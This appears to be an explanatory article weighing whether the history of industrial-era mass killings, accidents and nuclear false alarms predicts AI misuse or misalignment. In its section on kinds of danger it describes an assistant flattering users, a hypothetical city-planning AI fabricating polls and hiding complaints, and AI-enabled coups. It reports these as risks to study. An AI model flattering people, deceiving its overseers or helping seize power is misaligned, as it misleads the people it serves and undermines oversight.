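# Human perpetrators of industrial-era catastrophe and what they imply about AI misuse and misalignment

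## What is the argument from human perpetrators, and what does it claim about AI?

The argument from human perpetrators uses history to predict where the gravest dangers of artificial intelligence will come from. States, leaders and political movements fought the world wars, carried out the genocides of the twentieth century and built the nuclear arsenals, using machines that had no purposes of their own. People who make this argument expect AI to follow the same course, so they worry about what dictators, armies and criminals will do with it. They find little in the past to make them worry about an AI system with goals of its own. "Perpetrators" here are the people who ordered, organised or carried out a mass killing. The "industrial record" means the wars, genocides, industrial accidents and nuclear dangers since 1914, when people use them as evidence about powerful technology.

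The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari conceded in a speech at the CogX Festival in London on 12 September 2023 that steam engines and aeroplanes had once caused alarm like that over AI, and that things had turned out all right in the end, as Taylor reported in *‘Sapiens’ author says AI is an alien threat* (2023). But he said it took a century or more of failures to get industrial life roughly right, including the "huge and terrible experiments" of European imperialism, twentieth-century communism and Nazism. (His figure of "billions" of lives lost is rhetorical.) He thought humanity might not survive a similar process of learning with AI.

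But in the same speech he distinguished AI from every earlier invention because it can make decisions on its own. "Atom bombs could not make decisions," he said; a human being chose to bomb Hiroshima.

The first remark treats the industrial age as a precedent for AI, while the second gives a reason to doubt that AI has any precedent. The argument from human perpetrators accepts the history but sets aside the remark about decisions, whereas Harari keeps both. *Nexus*, his 2024 history of information networks, warns that AI could inflame conflicts between human powers or end up ruling over all of them. His short essay *Artificial Intelligence* treats loss of control as the main risk. At Davos in January 2026, he said that a knife is a tool whose owner decides what to do with it, but AI is a knife that can choose for itself between cutting salad and committing murder (quoted in The Christian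 Post, *Historian warns AI will take over religion, law*).

### Why people reach for the industrial age

One reason for comparing AI to the industrial revolution is the size of its potential impact. Forecasters define "transformative AI" as AI with an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) repeats this definition in setting out Google DeepMind's safety plans. Another reason is political. Railways and steamships gave the countries that had them the means to rule the countries that did not, and Harari, according to Philosophy Now's review *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, foresees a "data colonialism" built on AI in the same way. *AI futures* (2026), a commentary on his book, draws a similar parallel with the military inventions behind colonialism and the world wars, but adds that the contest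 between AI and humans may come to matter more than any contest among humans. A third reason is the difficulty of turning back. When Gardels, in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, asked Harari whether companies could simply switch off an AI that got out of hand, Harari asked in reply how anyone would pull the plug on the industrial revolution.

Using the industrial age as evidence, and not just as an illustration, means treating it as a reference class, a set of past cases used to estimate how likely something is in a new case. A bank does this when it decides whether to lend to a new restaurant by checking how many of the town's other new restaurants closed within two years, even if it knows nothing about the cook. Forecasters call this the outside view, in contrast to the inside view, which works from the details of the case at hand. AI forecasters use both. Shah and colleagues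 cite a 2021 estimate by Tom Davidson that left out everything specific about how AI might develop and relied on reference classes alone. It gave an 8 per cent chance of AI matching people at virtually any cognitive task by 2036.

The reliability of the outside view depends on the choice of reference class. The bank gets one answer from all restaurants and another from restaurants on that street, and it can't tell from the figures which to use.

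### The kinds of danger

Misuse is intentional harm that people cause with an AI system that does what they ask, as when a swindler clones a young man's voice and phones his grandmother for money. Shah and colleagues define it more narrowly, requiring that the user act against the developer's wishes. A comparison with industrial-era perpetrators needs the broader definition because they often controlled both their weapons and the factories that made them. Similarly, a government that builds an AI system to persecute part of its population is both user and developer, so the narrower definition would exclude it.

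Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of aims that its developers and users did not intend. Flattery is an everyday example. A student tells an assistant that she really likes an argument, and the assistant calls it strong, though it would have called the same argument weak if she had said she disliked it. Shah and colleagues trace this to training in which the people who rated answers tended to reward those that matched their own views, so the system learned to agree with people when its developers wanted an honest opinion. They also describe more serious scenarios, in which the system's goals are more far-reaching. In one, an AI system helping to plan a city settles on a single layout for every neighbourhood, fabricates polls that show public support and hides the complaints. Misalignment is a greater worry with AI agents, which plan and carry out many steps towards a goal with little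 human direction.

An accident is harm from a system that fails or behaves in a way nobody wanted. For example, an assistant might make a joke about death, normally a good one, to a user who is at a funeral and has not mentioned it. Misalignment also produces behaviour nobody wanted, so Shah and colleagues distinguish the two by cause. They call it misalignment if the cause is in the system or its training, as with the flattery, and a mistake if the cause is in circumstances the system had no way of knowing, as at the funeral.

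*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) proposed the term "structural risk" for danger that arises because a technology changes people's incentives, even if nobody misuses it and nothing malfunctions. For example, job seekers might begin to use AI to send out hundreds of applications each. Employers would then need AI to sift them, so applicants would have to send still more, and good candidates would be overlooked even though everyone had acted sensibly and the software had worked as intended.

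Power concentration is the gathering of political, military or economic control in the hands of one person or a small group. Online shopping is an everyday example. Anyone can sell goods over the internet, but "there is only one Amazon," as DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman puts it in a passage that Gardels read to Harari. AI could bring the same tendency to politics. Shah and colleagues point out that as machines take over more kinds of work, a person with bad intentions depends less on other people's help. The extreme case is an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group illegitimately seizes state power by relying on AI systems instead of human supporters. Such a coup is misuse, but the danger is structural when power concentrates without anyone planning it.

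These categories overlap, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge of their own, and negligence is hard to place in any of them. A company that releases a system it had reason to think unsafe does not intend harm, but few would call it innocent. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one commenter placed such cases somewhere between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX disasters accidents and still blame Boeing, while "structural" suggests to him that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) instead divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It puts loss of control under malfunctions, alongside ordinary unreliability, and has no separate chapter on power concentration.

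The most important distinction for the argument from human perpetrators is between misuse, in which a person has the harmful aim, and misalignment, in which the AI has it.

### The argument step by step

Laid out in order, the argument has three premises and two conclusions.

(1) The industrial record is the best guide to the dangers of AI.

(2) People drove the worst events in that record.

(3) The machines in that record had no goals of their own.

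(4a) So the dangers to expect from AI are misuse and power concentration.

(4b) So the record gives little reason to expect a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

Step 1 picks the reference class. Its most prominent support is the view that AI belongs with earlier general-purpose inventions, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend in *AI as Normal Technology*. The word "best" in this step matters because someone could find the industrial age instructive and still think that something else, such as experiments on present AI systems, is more informative.

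Step 2, the claim that people drove the worst events, is informative only if it means that somebody aimed at the killing, or at least ordered the actions that led to it and accepted the deaths. Historians can check that claim case by case, and it could be true of some events and false of others. If designing or running the technology were enough, as engineers and operators did with the reactor at Chernobyl, the step would be true of any conceivable machine disaster.

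Step 3 is consistent with the fact that some industrial machines steered themselves. A homing torpedo of the Second World War, for example, followed the sound of a ship's propellers without further orders. But a crew had chosen to fire it, and it could not form a plan, want a different target or resist being switched off. This is what Harari means when he writes that "knives and bombs do not themselves decide whom to kill."

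Step 4a needs only the first two premises. If people caused the worst harms from earlier powerful machines, and AI resembles those machines, then people will probably cause the worst harms from AI. Step 4b also needs the third premise, so someone can accept 4a and reject 4b without contradiction. Harari does this when he lists both human conflict and machine rule among the dangers.

A newsletter from the technology vendor Electe comes closer to holding both halves of the argument. It responds to a story Harari likes to tell about social media. He told Gardels that the platforms instructed their algorithms to hold users' attention, and that the algorithms discovered that hatred and outrage did this best, though nobody had asked for hatred. He sees this as an early example of machines making decisions. Electe's *Harari Is Reading the Real Risk of AI Wrong* replies that the outrage served revenue,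 a goal people had chosen in a meeting. It argues that calling AI an agent "quietly absolves the agents who actually decide." The diagnosis affects the remedy, so those who fear an alien mind will try to contain it, while those who blame business incentives will try to change the incentives. A vendor's newsletter carries little authority, but this one states the position more bluntly than most.

### Two readings of step 4b

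"The record gives little reason to expect a catastrophe from misaligned AI" can mean two things. It can mean that the record of wars and genocides provides no evidence about misalignment either way, so it shouldn't change how dangerous one thinks misalignment is. It can also mean that the record shows misalignment to be unlikely, so it should make one less worried. People easily confuse the two because "this gives me no reason to worry" is often taken to mean "this gives me a reason not to worry."

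A simple parallel is a patient whose medical file covers thirty years and records no allergic reaction to peanuts. The file is good evidence that she isn't allergic if she has eaten peanuts every week, but it is no evidence if she has never eaten one. In that case, a doctor who relied on it could kill her.

The difference can be put exactly with a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Let M be the hypothesis that misaligned AI will cause a catastrophe, and let E be the industrial record, with its human perpetrators and its machines without goals. The ratio is

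P(E | M) / P(E | not M),

the probability of such a record if M is true, divided by its probability if M is false. Bayes' rule then gives the new odds on M as the old odds multiplied by this ratio. The silent reading sets the ratio at 1. On the other reading it is below 1, because a record like this one would be more to be expected in a world where misaligned AI is harmless.

Someone who starts with a 10 per cent chance of M, which is odds of 1 to 9, stays at 10 per cent if the ratio is 1. If the ratio is one quarter, a figure chosen only for illustration, her odds fall to 1 to 36, or about 2.7 per cent. The silent reading does not make a high estimate unreasonable, since a person who starts at 50 per cent, for whatever reason, stays there.

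So the silent reading of 4b is compatible with any level of danger from misaligned AI, even a very high one. Combined with 4a, it implies that we can learn a good deal about misuse from history but have to learn about misalignment from other sources. The other reading is a claim about how large the danger is. Its defenders need to explain why machines without goals count as a test that AI could have failed, since the absence of machine perpetrators does not by itself imply a ratio below 1.

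The choice matters for, say, a government with a fixed budget for AI safety. If the record shows that misalignment is unlikely, officials can cite it to justify putting most of the money into stopping criminals and would-be autocrats. If the record isn't evidence about misalignment either way, it still supports spending on those threats, but officials can't use it to estimate the risk of misalignment. Spending on one danger may also affect the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for aligning AI plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse.

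## Who decided on the mass killings of the industrial era?

Human responsibility for the worst events is easiest to confirm for the German war in Europe, because the orders survive. Adolf Hitler signed the directive to attack Poland on 31 August 1939 and the directive to prepare the invasion of the Soviet Union on 18 December 1940. The general staff turned these directives into plans, and ministries, railways and arms firms supplied the troops. Officers chose where to send the tanks and aircraft that made the advance fast. The official Russian estimate of Soviet deaths is 26.6 million. Historians' estimates of the war's worldwide death toll range from 50 million to more than 80 million.

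Many of those people were killed without modern weapons. In 1941 Herbert Backe of the German food ministry drew up the Hunger Plan, which *Starvation Genocide and the Triumph of Raphael Lemkin* describes as a scheme to secure food for the army in the third year of the war. The planners meant to feed the troops from occupied Soviet land and knew the people living there would starve. About three million Soviet prisoners of war died in German hands, most of them from hunger, cold and disease.

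Japan's war had no single author. In September 1931 officers of the Kwantung Army, the Japanese garrison in Manchuria, set off a bomb beside a railway line, blamed the Chinese and used the incident to conquer the region without approval from Tokyo. In July 1937 a skirmish near Beijing grew into full-scale war after the cabinet sent reinforcements and commanders in the field pressed on. The attack on the United States and the European colonies in December 1941, by contrast, followed months of formal meetings, the last of them in the presence of Emperor Hirohito. Estimates of Chinese deaths between 1937 and 1945 mostly run from 14 to 20 million. People took every one of these decisions, but they were a handful of insubordinate officers, several cabinets and an emperor whose share of the blame historians still dispute. (The outbreak of the First World War is harder to pin on anyone's intention.)

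### The Holocaust

Few historians doubt that Hitler authorised the murder of Europe's Jews, but no written order from him has survived, and they disagree about when in 1941 he decided on it. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, directed the killing. In January 1942 his deputy Reinhard Heydrich called senior officials to a villa in the Berlin suburb of Wannsee to secure their ministries' cooperation. Yad Vashem, Israel's official Holocaust memorial, cites scholarly estimates of between 5.1 million and 6.2 million Jewish dead.

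The largest single campaign was Operation Reinhard, which the SS officer Odilo Globocnik ran from Lublin in occupied Poland. *Genetic and phylogeographic evidence for Jewish Holocaust victims* puts its toll at nearly two million and notes that its three death camps, Belzec, Sobibor and Treblinka, had no purpose other than murder. Officials decided which ghetto to empty next, and railway staff found the trains to take the victims to the camps, where engines pumped exhaust fumes into sealed rooms to kill them.

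Records of those trains later made it possible to measure the speed of the killing. In a 1987 book, the historian Yitzhak Arad listed about 500 transports from some 400 Jewish communities, with the date, number of victims and destination of each. Lewi Stone, a mathematical biologist, added up the victims day by day and combined the results with other surviving data, as he explains in The Conversation's *Quantifying the Holocaust*. Earlier researchers had mostly worked with yearly totals, which concealed a surge in the late summer and autumn of 1942. The study itself, *Quantifying the Holocaust* (2019), puts the death toll at more than 1.47 million in about 100 days, which is nearly 15,000 a day and over a quarter of all the Jews whom the Nazis murdered. The figure includes people shot outside the camps.

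The surge came after Hitler, according to an SS officer whom Stone quotes, "ordered all action speeded up" on 23 July 1942. The rate fell again only when few Jews remained alive in the area. Stone's figure therefore shows how fast an organisation could kill at full effort with a railway network. It does not isolate the railway's contribution, because he had no similar campaign without trains to compare it with.

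### Hiroshima

Harry Truman inherited the atomic bomb project when he became president in April 1945. It was almost complete, and most of the people running it assumed that the United States would use the weapon. On 1 June a committee of senior officials advised him to use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible, without warning, on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes. A separate group of officers and scientists drew up a list of target cities, from which the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, removed Kyoto. On 25 July General Thomas Handy ordered the air force to drop the first bomb on Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata or Nagasaki as soon after about 3 August as the weather allowed.

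General Leslie Groves, who ran the atomic bomb project, later described Truman's part as a decision not to interfere with existing plans. If he was right, Truman decided less than popular accounts suggest. But officials still debated the target and sent a written order through a chain of command, and any of several people could have stopped it.

Truman also wrote in his diary that the target would be military and that women and children would be spared. A bomb of that size, aimed at the middle of a city, could not have spared them. So the bombing of Hiroshima fits the looser version of the premise, in which leaders order an attack and accept the deaths, better than the version in which killing civilians is the whole purpose.

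The Americans who carried out the atomic bombings of Japan left very few decisions to machines. At Hiroshima, the bombardier, Thomas Ferebee, aimed at a T-shaped bridge, and a radar fuse set off the bomb about 600 metres above the ground, a height the bomb's designers had fixed in advance. American estimates soon after the war put the dead at around 70,000, while the city of Hiroshima estimates about 140,000 by the end of 1945. Three days later, the crew carrying the second bomb flew on to Nagasaki because cloud and smoke hid Kokura, their primary target.

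### Rwanda, where most killers used hand tools

On 6 April 1994 unidentified attackers shot down the plane of Rwanda's president, Juvénal Habyarimana, a member of the Hutu majority. Within days, hardliners in the army and the ruling party took control of the state and began exterminating the Tutsi minority. Scholars disagree about when the planning began, but they generally agree that the state policy of eliminating all Tutsi took effect almost immediately after the president's death (McDoom 2020, *Contested Counting*). The army, the presidential guard, the police, youth militias and ordinary Hutu citizens carried out the killings. Jean Kambanda, the prime minister of the new government, later pleaded guilty to genocide before an international tribunal.

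Estimates of the toll begin with a subtraction: the Tutsi living in Rwanda just before the genocide, minus those who survived. The demographer William Seltzer put the first number at 657,000, according to Human Rights Watch's *Numbers*, and taking away 150,000 survivors leaves 507,000 dead. His starting point was the 1991 census, which recorded too few Tutsi, partly because many of them had reason to register as Hutu. Verpoorten (2020), in *How Many Died in Rwanda?*, used the records of local administrators, who knew the families personally. She arrived at 754,713 Tutsi in 1991, let that number grow by 2.5 per cent a year until July 1994, and subtracted between 150,000 and 250,000 survivors:

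754,713 × 1.025^2.96 − 250,000 ≈ 562,000

754,713 × 1.025^2.96 − 150,000 ≈ 662,000

McDoom, who also drew on local records, estimates 491,000 to 522,000. The Rwandan government's count, from 2000, is 1,074,017 dead, about 94 per cent of them Tutsi. That would be more Tutsi than Verpoorten estimates lived in the country, although she regards her population figure as a minimum.

The weapons were mostly simple. A survivors' organisation went from house to house in the western prefecture of Kibuye and recorded 59,050 victims. Verwimp (2001), in *A Quantitative Analysis of Genocide in Kibuye Prefecture, Rwanda*, found that killers used machetes on 53 per cent of them, clubs on 17 per cent, guns on 15 per cent and grenades on 2 per cent. These shares are approximate, because the interviewers had no statistical training and the records vary widely in quality between districts. They also understate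 the importance of guns, which soldiers and police used to break the resistance of large crowds before others moved in with blades. Still, the most common weapon was the machete, a farm tool that most Rwandan households already owned (Verwimp 2006, *Machetes and Firearms*).

One way to estimate how much industrial means added once the intent existed is to compare the rates of killing in Rwanda and Operation Reinhard. In The Conversation, Stone puts Rwanda's rate at 8,000 deaths a day, about half that of Operation Reinhard, assuming 800,000 deaths over 100 days. McDoom's and Verpoorten's lower ranges for the death toll give 4,900 to 6,600 a day.

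But an average over 100 days is misleading, since the killing in Rwanda came early. Verwimp estimates that three-quarters of Kibuye's Tutsi victims died before the end of April. If the same was true nationwide and the total toll was 500,000, people armed mainly with machetes and clubs killed more than 15,000 a day for over three weeks, which matches Stone's figure for the death camps and the mass shootings around them. Kibuye was probably worse than average, but even if only half of the country's victims died in April, the rate was above 10,000 a day.

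So killing at that speed did not require railways and gas chambers. They allowed the Nazis to keep it up for three months, over a much larger territory and with far fewer killers than in Rwanda, where local courts prosecuted around half a million people for violent crimes.

### What one radio station added

The Rwandan genocide is also one of the few mass killings for which researchers have tried to measure how much a single technology, in this case radio, contributed. Hardliners founded Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM) in 1993, and it became a popular station. During the genocide its presenters called Tutsi people "cockroaches", urged listeners to kill them and sometimes read out people's names and whereabouts.

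Comparing places with and without the station would not be enough, because its founders may have put their transmitters where people were already hostile to Tutsi. Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, got round this with the help of Rwanda's hills. Two villages in the same district can lie equally far from a transmitter and yet differ in reception because a ridge blocks the signal to one of them. He predicted reception from a terrain map, took the number of people prosecuted in each of 1,065 villages as his measure of participation, and estimated an equation of this form:

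log(prosecutions) = β × (share of village with reception) + controls + district effect + error

The controls include altitude and distance from the transmitter, so β measures the effect of differences in reception caused by the hills in between. Yanagizawa-Drott estimates β at between 0.484 and 0.526. Since the equation is in logarithms, these estimates mean that full reception raised the number of people prosecuted by 62 to 69 per cent compared with no reception. The national effect was much smaller because the signal covered only about a fifth of the average village. He attributes 51,000 perpetrators to the station, roughly 10 per cent of the total.

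About 22,000 of the 51,000 were militia members, and most of these lived where neighbouring villages could hear the broadcasts, which suggests that listeners recruited others. He ran the same test on Radio Rwanda, the state station, whose broadcasts were much less extreme, and found no detectable effect. The 10 per cent is a share of participants. The share of deaths could be higher, because militias killed more people per member than civilians did.

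Other researchers doubt that the effect was so large. Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, objects that reception is a poor guide to listening. About 34 per cent of households owned a radio, but the signal reached only about 20 per cent of the population, and people elsewhere in rural Africa carried radios into the fields or gathered where reception was good. He also found that adding reception to the model did not improve its predictions for villages that had not been used to fit it. Nyseth Nzitatira, Billing and Edgerton (2024), in *How Radio Affects Violent Conflict*, used what they regard as better measures of coverage and participation and found no significant link between them, but violence was more likely to begin immediately in places with coverage.

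Straus's *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects* reports a survey of 210 prisoners who had confessed to taking part in the genocide. About 85 per cent of those who answered the question said that radio had not led them to join the attacks, and nobody named it as the main reason. Most had joined after someone approached them in person, usually an official, a local notable or a group of violent men. Prisoners may lie about their motives, but blaming the radio would have been a convenient excuse. Straus also found that the most inflammatory surviving broadcasts date from mid-May or later, when most of the victims were already dead. He still thinks the station had a marginal effect, by helping hardliners coordinate and by showing listeners who was in charge.

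Evidence since 2014 suggests that 10 per cent is closer to an upper limit than to a midpoint. RTLM probably did more to start the killing early in some places than to increase the number of killers nationwide.

Armed men on the ground appear to have made a far bigger difference than radio. The economist Thorsten Rogall compared villages that were easy to reach with villages where heavy rain had turned the dirt tracks to mud. Fewer soldiers and militiamen reached the muddy ones, and fewer civilians there took part. The results summary in Rogall (2021), in *Data and Code*, gives 7.3 additional civilian perpetrators for each additional member of an armed group. At that rate, the 50,000 men in those groups would account for 365,000 civilian perpetrators, assuming that every man had the same effect as the ones the rain kept away. The American Economic Association's *Mobilizing the masses to murder*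 (2021) reports his conclusion that these men, about a tenth of all perpetrators, were ultimately responsible for more than 80 per cent of Tutsi deaths. The figures for radio and for armed groups overlap, because militiamen also listened to RTLM. But if both are even roughly right, armed groups backed by the state contributed more to the killing than RTLM did.

### Leaders, ideologies and states

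"People drove it" can refer to an individual leader, an ideology or the organisation of a state, and how much each mattered varied from case to case. It is hard to imagine the Holocaust without Hitler. But in Rwanda the head of state died before the genocide began, and others took over the government within days. Japan kept fighting its war in China through repeated changes of prime minister.

Ideology determined who the victims would be. Nazi antisemitism made Jews a target wherever German power reached, and Hutu extremists treated every Tutsi, including infants, as an ally of the rebel army that had invaded in 1990. Yanagizawa-Drott reports that the political scientist Barbara Harff compared many countries and found that a conflict is significantly more likely to turn into political mass killing when the ruling elite has made persecution its official ideology. But hatred alone does not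 supply weapons, lists or roadblocks, and many hateful movements never kill on this scale.

All the cases involved state organisation. Rwanda was one of the poorest countries in the world, but its administration reached down to leaders responsible for ten households each, who knew every family and its ethnic group. Identity cards also recorded ethnicity, and killers at roadblocks asked to see them. The same administration kept the local registers that demographers now use to count the dead. Straus names the state's ability to mobilise people locally as one of three main causes of the genocide, along with the civil war and a long history of ethnic classification.

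Killers without a state account for a very small share of the deaths. Yanagizawa-Drott cites Harff's figure of as many as 22 million noncombatants killed since 1945 in nearly fifty genocides and political mass killings. Elites who controlled a government typically instigated these killings. The Global Terrorism Database records roughly 400,000 deaths in terrorist attacks between 1970 and 2017. The periods and definitions don't match exactly, but the terrorist share is a few per cent at most, and groups that governed territory, such as Islamic State, were responsible for a good part of it. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect with money and trained chemists, killed 14 people when it released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995.

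Rwanda allows a comparison of state and rebel killings within one country. *Festive Days of Killing*, a study of the sounds of the massacres, puts the number of civilians killed by the rebels at 30,000 to 50,000, compared with 500,000 to 800,000 Tutsi killed under the Rwandan state. The rebel figure is very uncertain, and Verpoorten thinks it is impossible to establish a reliable one. The rebels were also a disciplined army about to become a government, so they are hardly typical of non-state groups.

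### Deliberate and accidental death

Genocide is deliberate by definition, so a list of genocides cannot by itself prove that the worst events of the industrial era were deliberate. A fairer test is to look for disasters from the same era that had no perpetrators and see how large they were.

The deadliest accident was probably the collapse of the Banqiao dam and dozens of others in the Chinese province of Henan in August 1975, after a typhoon brought more rain than their builders had planned for. The official count is about 26,000 drowned, and estimates that include later deaths from hunger and disease reach 230,000. In December 1984 a pesticide plant in the Indian city of Bhopal leaked toxic gas over the surrounding neighbourhoods. The state government confirmed 3,787 deaths, and Amnesty International put the total over the following twenty years at about 22,000. The reactor explosion at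 Chernobyl in April 1986 killed around 30 people within months. In 2005 a group of United Nations agencies and governments projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the people most exposed, and the highest widely cited forecasts for all of Europe reach 60,000.

The highest estimates for these three disasters total about 312,000 deaths. That is less than two-thirds of McDoom's lowest figure for Rwanda, and about a twentieth of the toll of the Holocaust. On the higher estimates, though, the worst accident, Banqiao, killed more people than the Hiroshima bomb. The comparison also leaves out disasters caused by policy, above all the Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961, which killed tens of millions of people, although on most accounts mass death was not the aim.

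Part of the reason for the gap is that perpetrators can notice who has escaped and go after them, while a failed machine stops doing damage once the water behind a dam runs out or a gas cloud disperses. In the hills of Bisesero, in Kibuye, Tutsi with few weapons held off their attackers for more than a month, according to Verwimp, and the attackers kept coming back.

The premise is well supported here. In Poland, at Hiroshima and in Rwanda, people selected the victims and could have called off the attack, and the pace of killing depended on what they ordered and whom they sent. The killing also ended when they lost power or ran out of victims, regardless of what happened to their equipment. Rwandan farmers still had their machetes in August 1994, after the rebels had driven the government out, and Polish trains kept using the line through Treblinka after the war.

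## Which disasters and near-disasters did nobody intend?

The First World War killed about nine million soldiers, and according to one well-known account, none of the governments that began it wanted a war on that scale. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use its outbreak, and the role of railways in it, as an example of structural risk.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe object to explanations that stop at the last step before the harm, whether that is a person who misused a machine or a part that failed. Someone who thinks of a disaster as misuse will want to change a malicious person's motives or access to the technology. Someone who thinks of it as an accident will want more careful engineers. Both assume that the outcome would have been very different if one person had acted differently, which is sometimes untrue. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest that asking why an avalanche's slope became so steep may be more useful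 than asking what set it off.

### The railways of 1914

The continental powers kept most of their trained soldiers at home as reservists. To fight, a government had to call these men up, equip them and carry them to the frontier, and only railways could move so many. According to HistoryNet, Germany planned for 56 army corps and needed 280 trains for each, or 15,680 in all. Staff officers spent years scheduling them on the same lines. A change to one train delayed the trains behind it, so the general staffs had good plans for calling up the whole army and poor ones for calling up part of it.

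After Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July 1914, Tsar Nicholas II of Russia wanted to mobilise against Austria-Hungary but not along the German frontier. His generals told him that a partial mobilisation would wreck the timetable for a full one, which Russia would need if Germany joined the war. He ordered full mobilisation on 30 July.

An army that mobilised first could attack while the enemy's reservists were still on their way, so each government had a reason to start as soon as a neighbour did. Germany had the strongest reason, because its generals planned to defeat France in the few weeks before Russia's slower army was ready, and every day of Russian mobilisation used up some of that time. They also planned to seize the Belgian railway junction at Liège within days of mobilising, so for Germany mobilising meant invading. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August and on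 France two days later. Even a government that wanted only to protect itself would have felt pressure to mobilise quickly, and its neighbours could not have told its precautions from preparations for an attack.

On 1 August 1914, a misleading report from London led Kaiser Wilhelm II to believe that France might stay out of the war, and he told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the army east against Russia alone. Moltke "refused point blank," Barbara Tuchman wrote in *The Guns of August* (quoted in Trainwatchers Journal's *The railways of August 1914*, 2014). The British historian A. J. P. Taylor went further, writing that railway timetables had "imposed" the war on Europe's statesmen. Derrick's *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914* takes that line as a starting point.

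Few historians now accept Taylor's claim as it stands. Ham, in *War by train timetable*, thinks the trains were hard to stop once moving, but that it was technically possible. Hermann von Staab, a German railway general, was so offended by Moltke's answer that he published a book after the war to show how he could have sent four of the seven armies east.

Other historians doubt that the governments were as defensive as the railway account assumes. Jarausch (1969), in *The Illusion of Limited War*, used the diary of an assistant to the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, to reconstruct the chancellor's thinking. Bethmann feared Russia's growing power, and he backed an Austrian war against Serbia knowing that it might bring in Russia and France. He hoped the crisis would split their alliance with Britain. The National Interest's *The Great War* calls Tuchman's reading of the timetables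 mistaken and reports that historians, including German ones, now give more weight to German responsibility than to accident.

Van Evera (1984) raises a different difficulty by arguing that railways helped defenders more than attackers. Defenders could rush reserves by train to wherever the enemy broke through, while attackers had to walk once they left their own lines. He also argues that Europeans wrongly believed railways favored attackers and expected short, decisive wars. If so, the danger came from a false belief about the technology. But part of his explanation has weakened too, since *Imagined War* (1914-1918-online, 2025) reports that recent research has overturned the old view that leaders counted on a short war.

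The railways probably did not cause the war by themselves, but it is plausible that they left diplomats with days where they might have had weeks. That is enough for Zwetsloot and Dafoe's argument, since they acknowledge that scholars still debate the point. Jarausch's account does not make the war a case of misuse either, because his chancellor risked a continental war that he hoped to avoid. A contributor to H-Diplo/ISSF, discussing the historian Marc Trachtenberg, similarly argues that only the danger of war would make any of the powers compromise, so a government could move closer to war without being committed to fighting one.

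### Three false alarms

Nuclear missiles reduced the time for decisions from days to minutes. A Soviet intercontinental missile took about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and a submarine-launched missile could take less, according to US Senators Hart and Goldwater's *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). The president would have had three to seven of those minutes to order retaliation, according to the memoirs of former CIA director Robert Gates, quoted in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

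On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, showed a mass Soviet attack, with more than 200 missiles launched from submarines. Staff had been testing software that simulated an attack, and the simulation reached the live display in a way that NORAD could never reproduce. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, which the National Security Archive calls a distortion. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but the request failed for lack of funds.

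Officers noticed within a minute that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Jimmy Carter, in a report that accompanies Odom (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*, that an emergency conference ruled out an attack in less than six minutes. Meanwhile, ten fighters had taken off, as had the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though he was not aboard. Brown was writing to reassure, and a later National Security Archive posting gives a version that is hard to reconcile with his. In that version, eight minutes after 1,400 missiles appeared on the screens, NORAD concluded that an attack was under way.

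The second alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980. NORAD checked its lines to other command posts by constantly sending them messages in the format of an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A 46-cent chip failed and began replacing some of the zeros with 2s. At Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, the screen showed two missiles from submarines and, 18 seconds later, 200. Within two minutes the duty controller had ordered crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. Four minutes after that, the screen showed 2,020 intercontinental missiles. The Pentagon's screen was blank until twelve minutes into the incident, when it showed 200 missiles, and then 220 that had supposedly already landed, according to the US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

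NORAD's own screen received its data by another route and showed none of this, so its staff could not see what they were sending out. But the sensors had again detected nothing, and the numbers did not follow any pattern that an attack would produce. All the command posts decided within minutes that the data were false, but they took 32 minutes to close the last conference. A real missile would have landed by then. Three days later, NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. The error came back, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

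Gates also describes a 3 a.m. phone call to Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. Brzezinski's military assistant told him that 250 missiles were coming, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when a third call ended the alarm. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980, which fits a 3 a.m. call much better.

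Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system that had entered service only that year reported the launch of one American missile, then more, up to five. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think the cause was sunlight reflecting off high clouds above a missile base in Montana, at an angle that occurs only near the equinox. Soviet radars gave leaders about 15 minutes to react, and the satellites were supposed to extend this to perhaps 30. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who commanded the satellite bunker, had to say whether the warning was real. He reported a false alarm because he reasoned that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles.

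Popular accounts probably overstate Petrov's role when they credit him with saving the world, because at least three levels of command stood between him and a decision, and Soviet plans called for waiting until warheads had exploded on Soviet soil. But he did not know what his superiors would do, and he contradicted a computer whose designers were proud that it made the assessment instead of a human. Investigators later tried to blame him for the incident.

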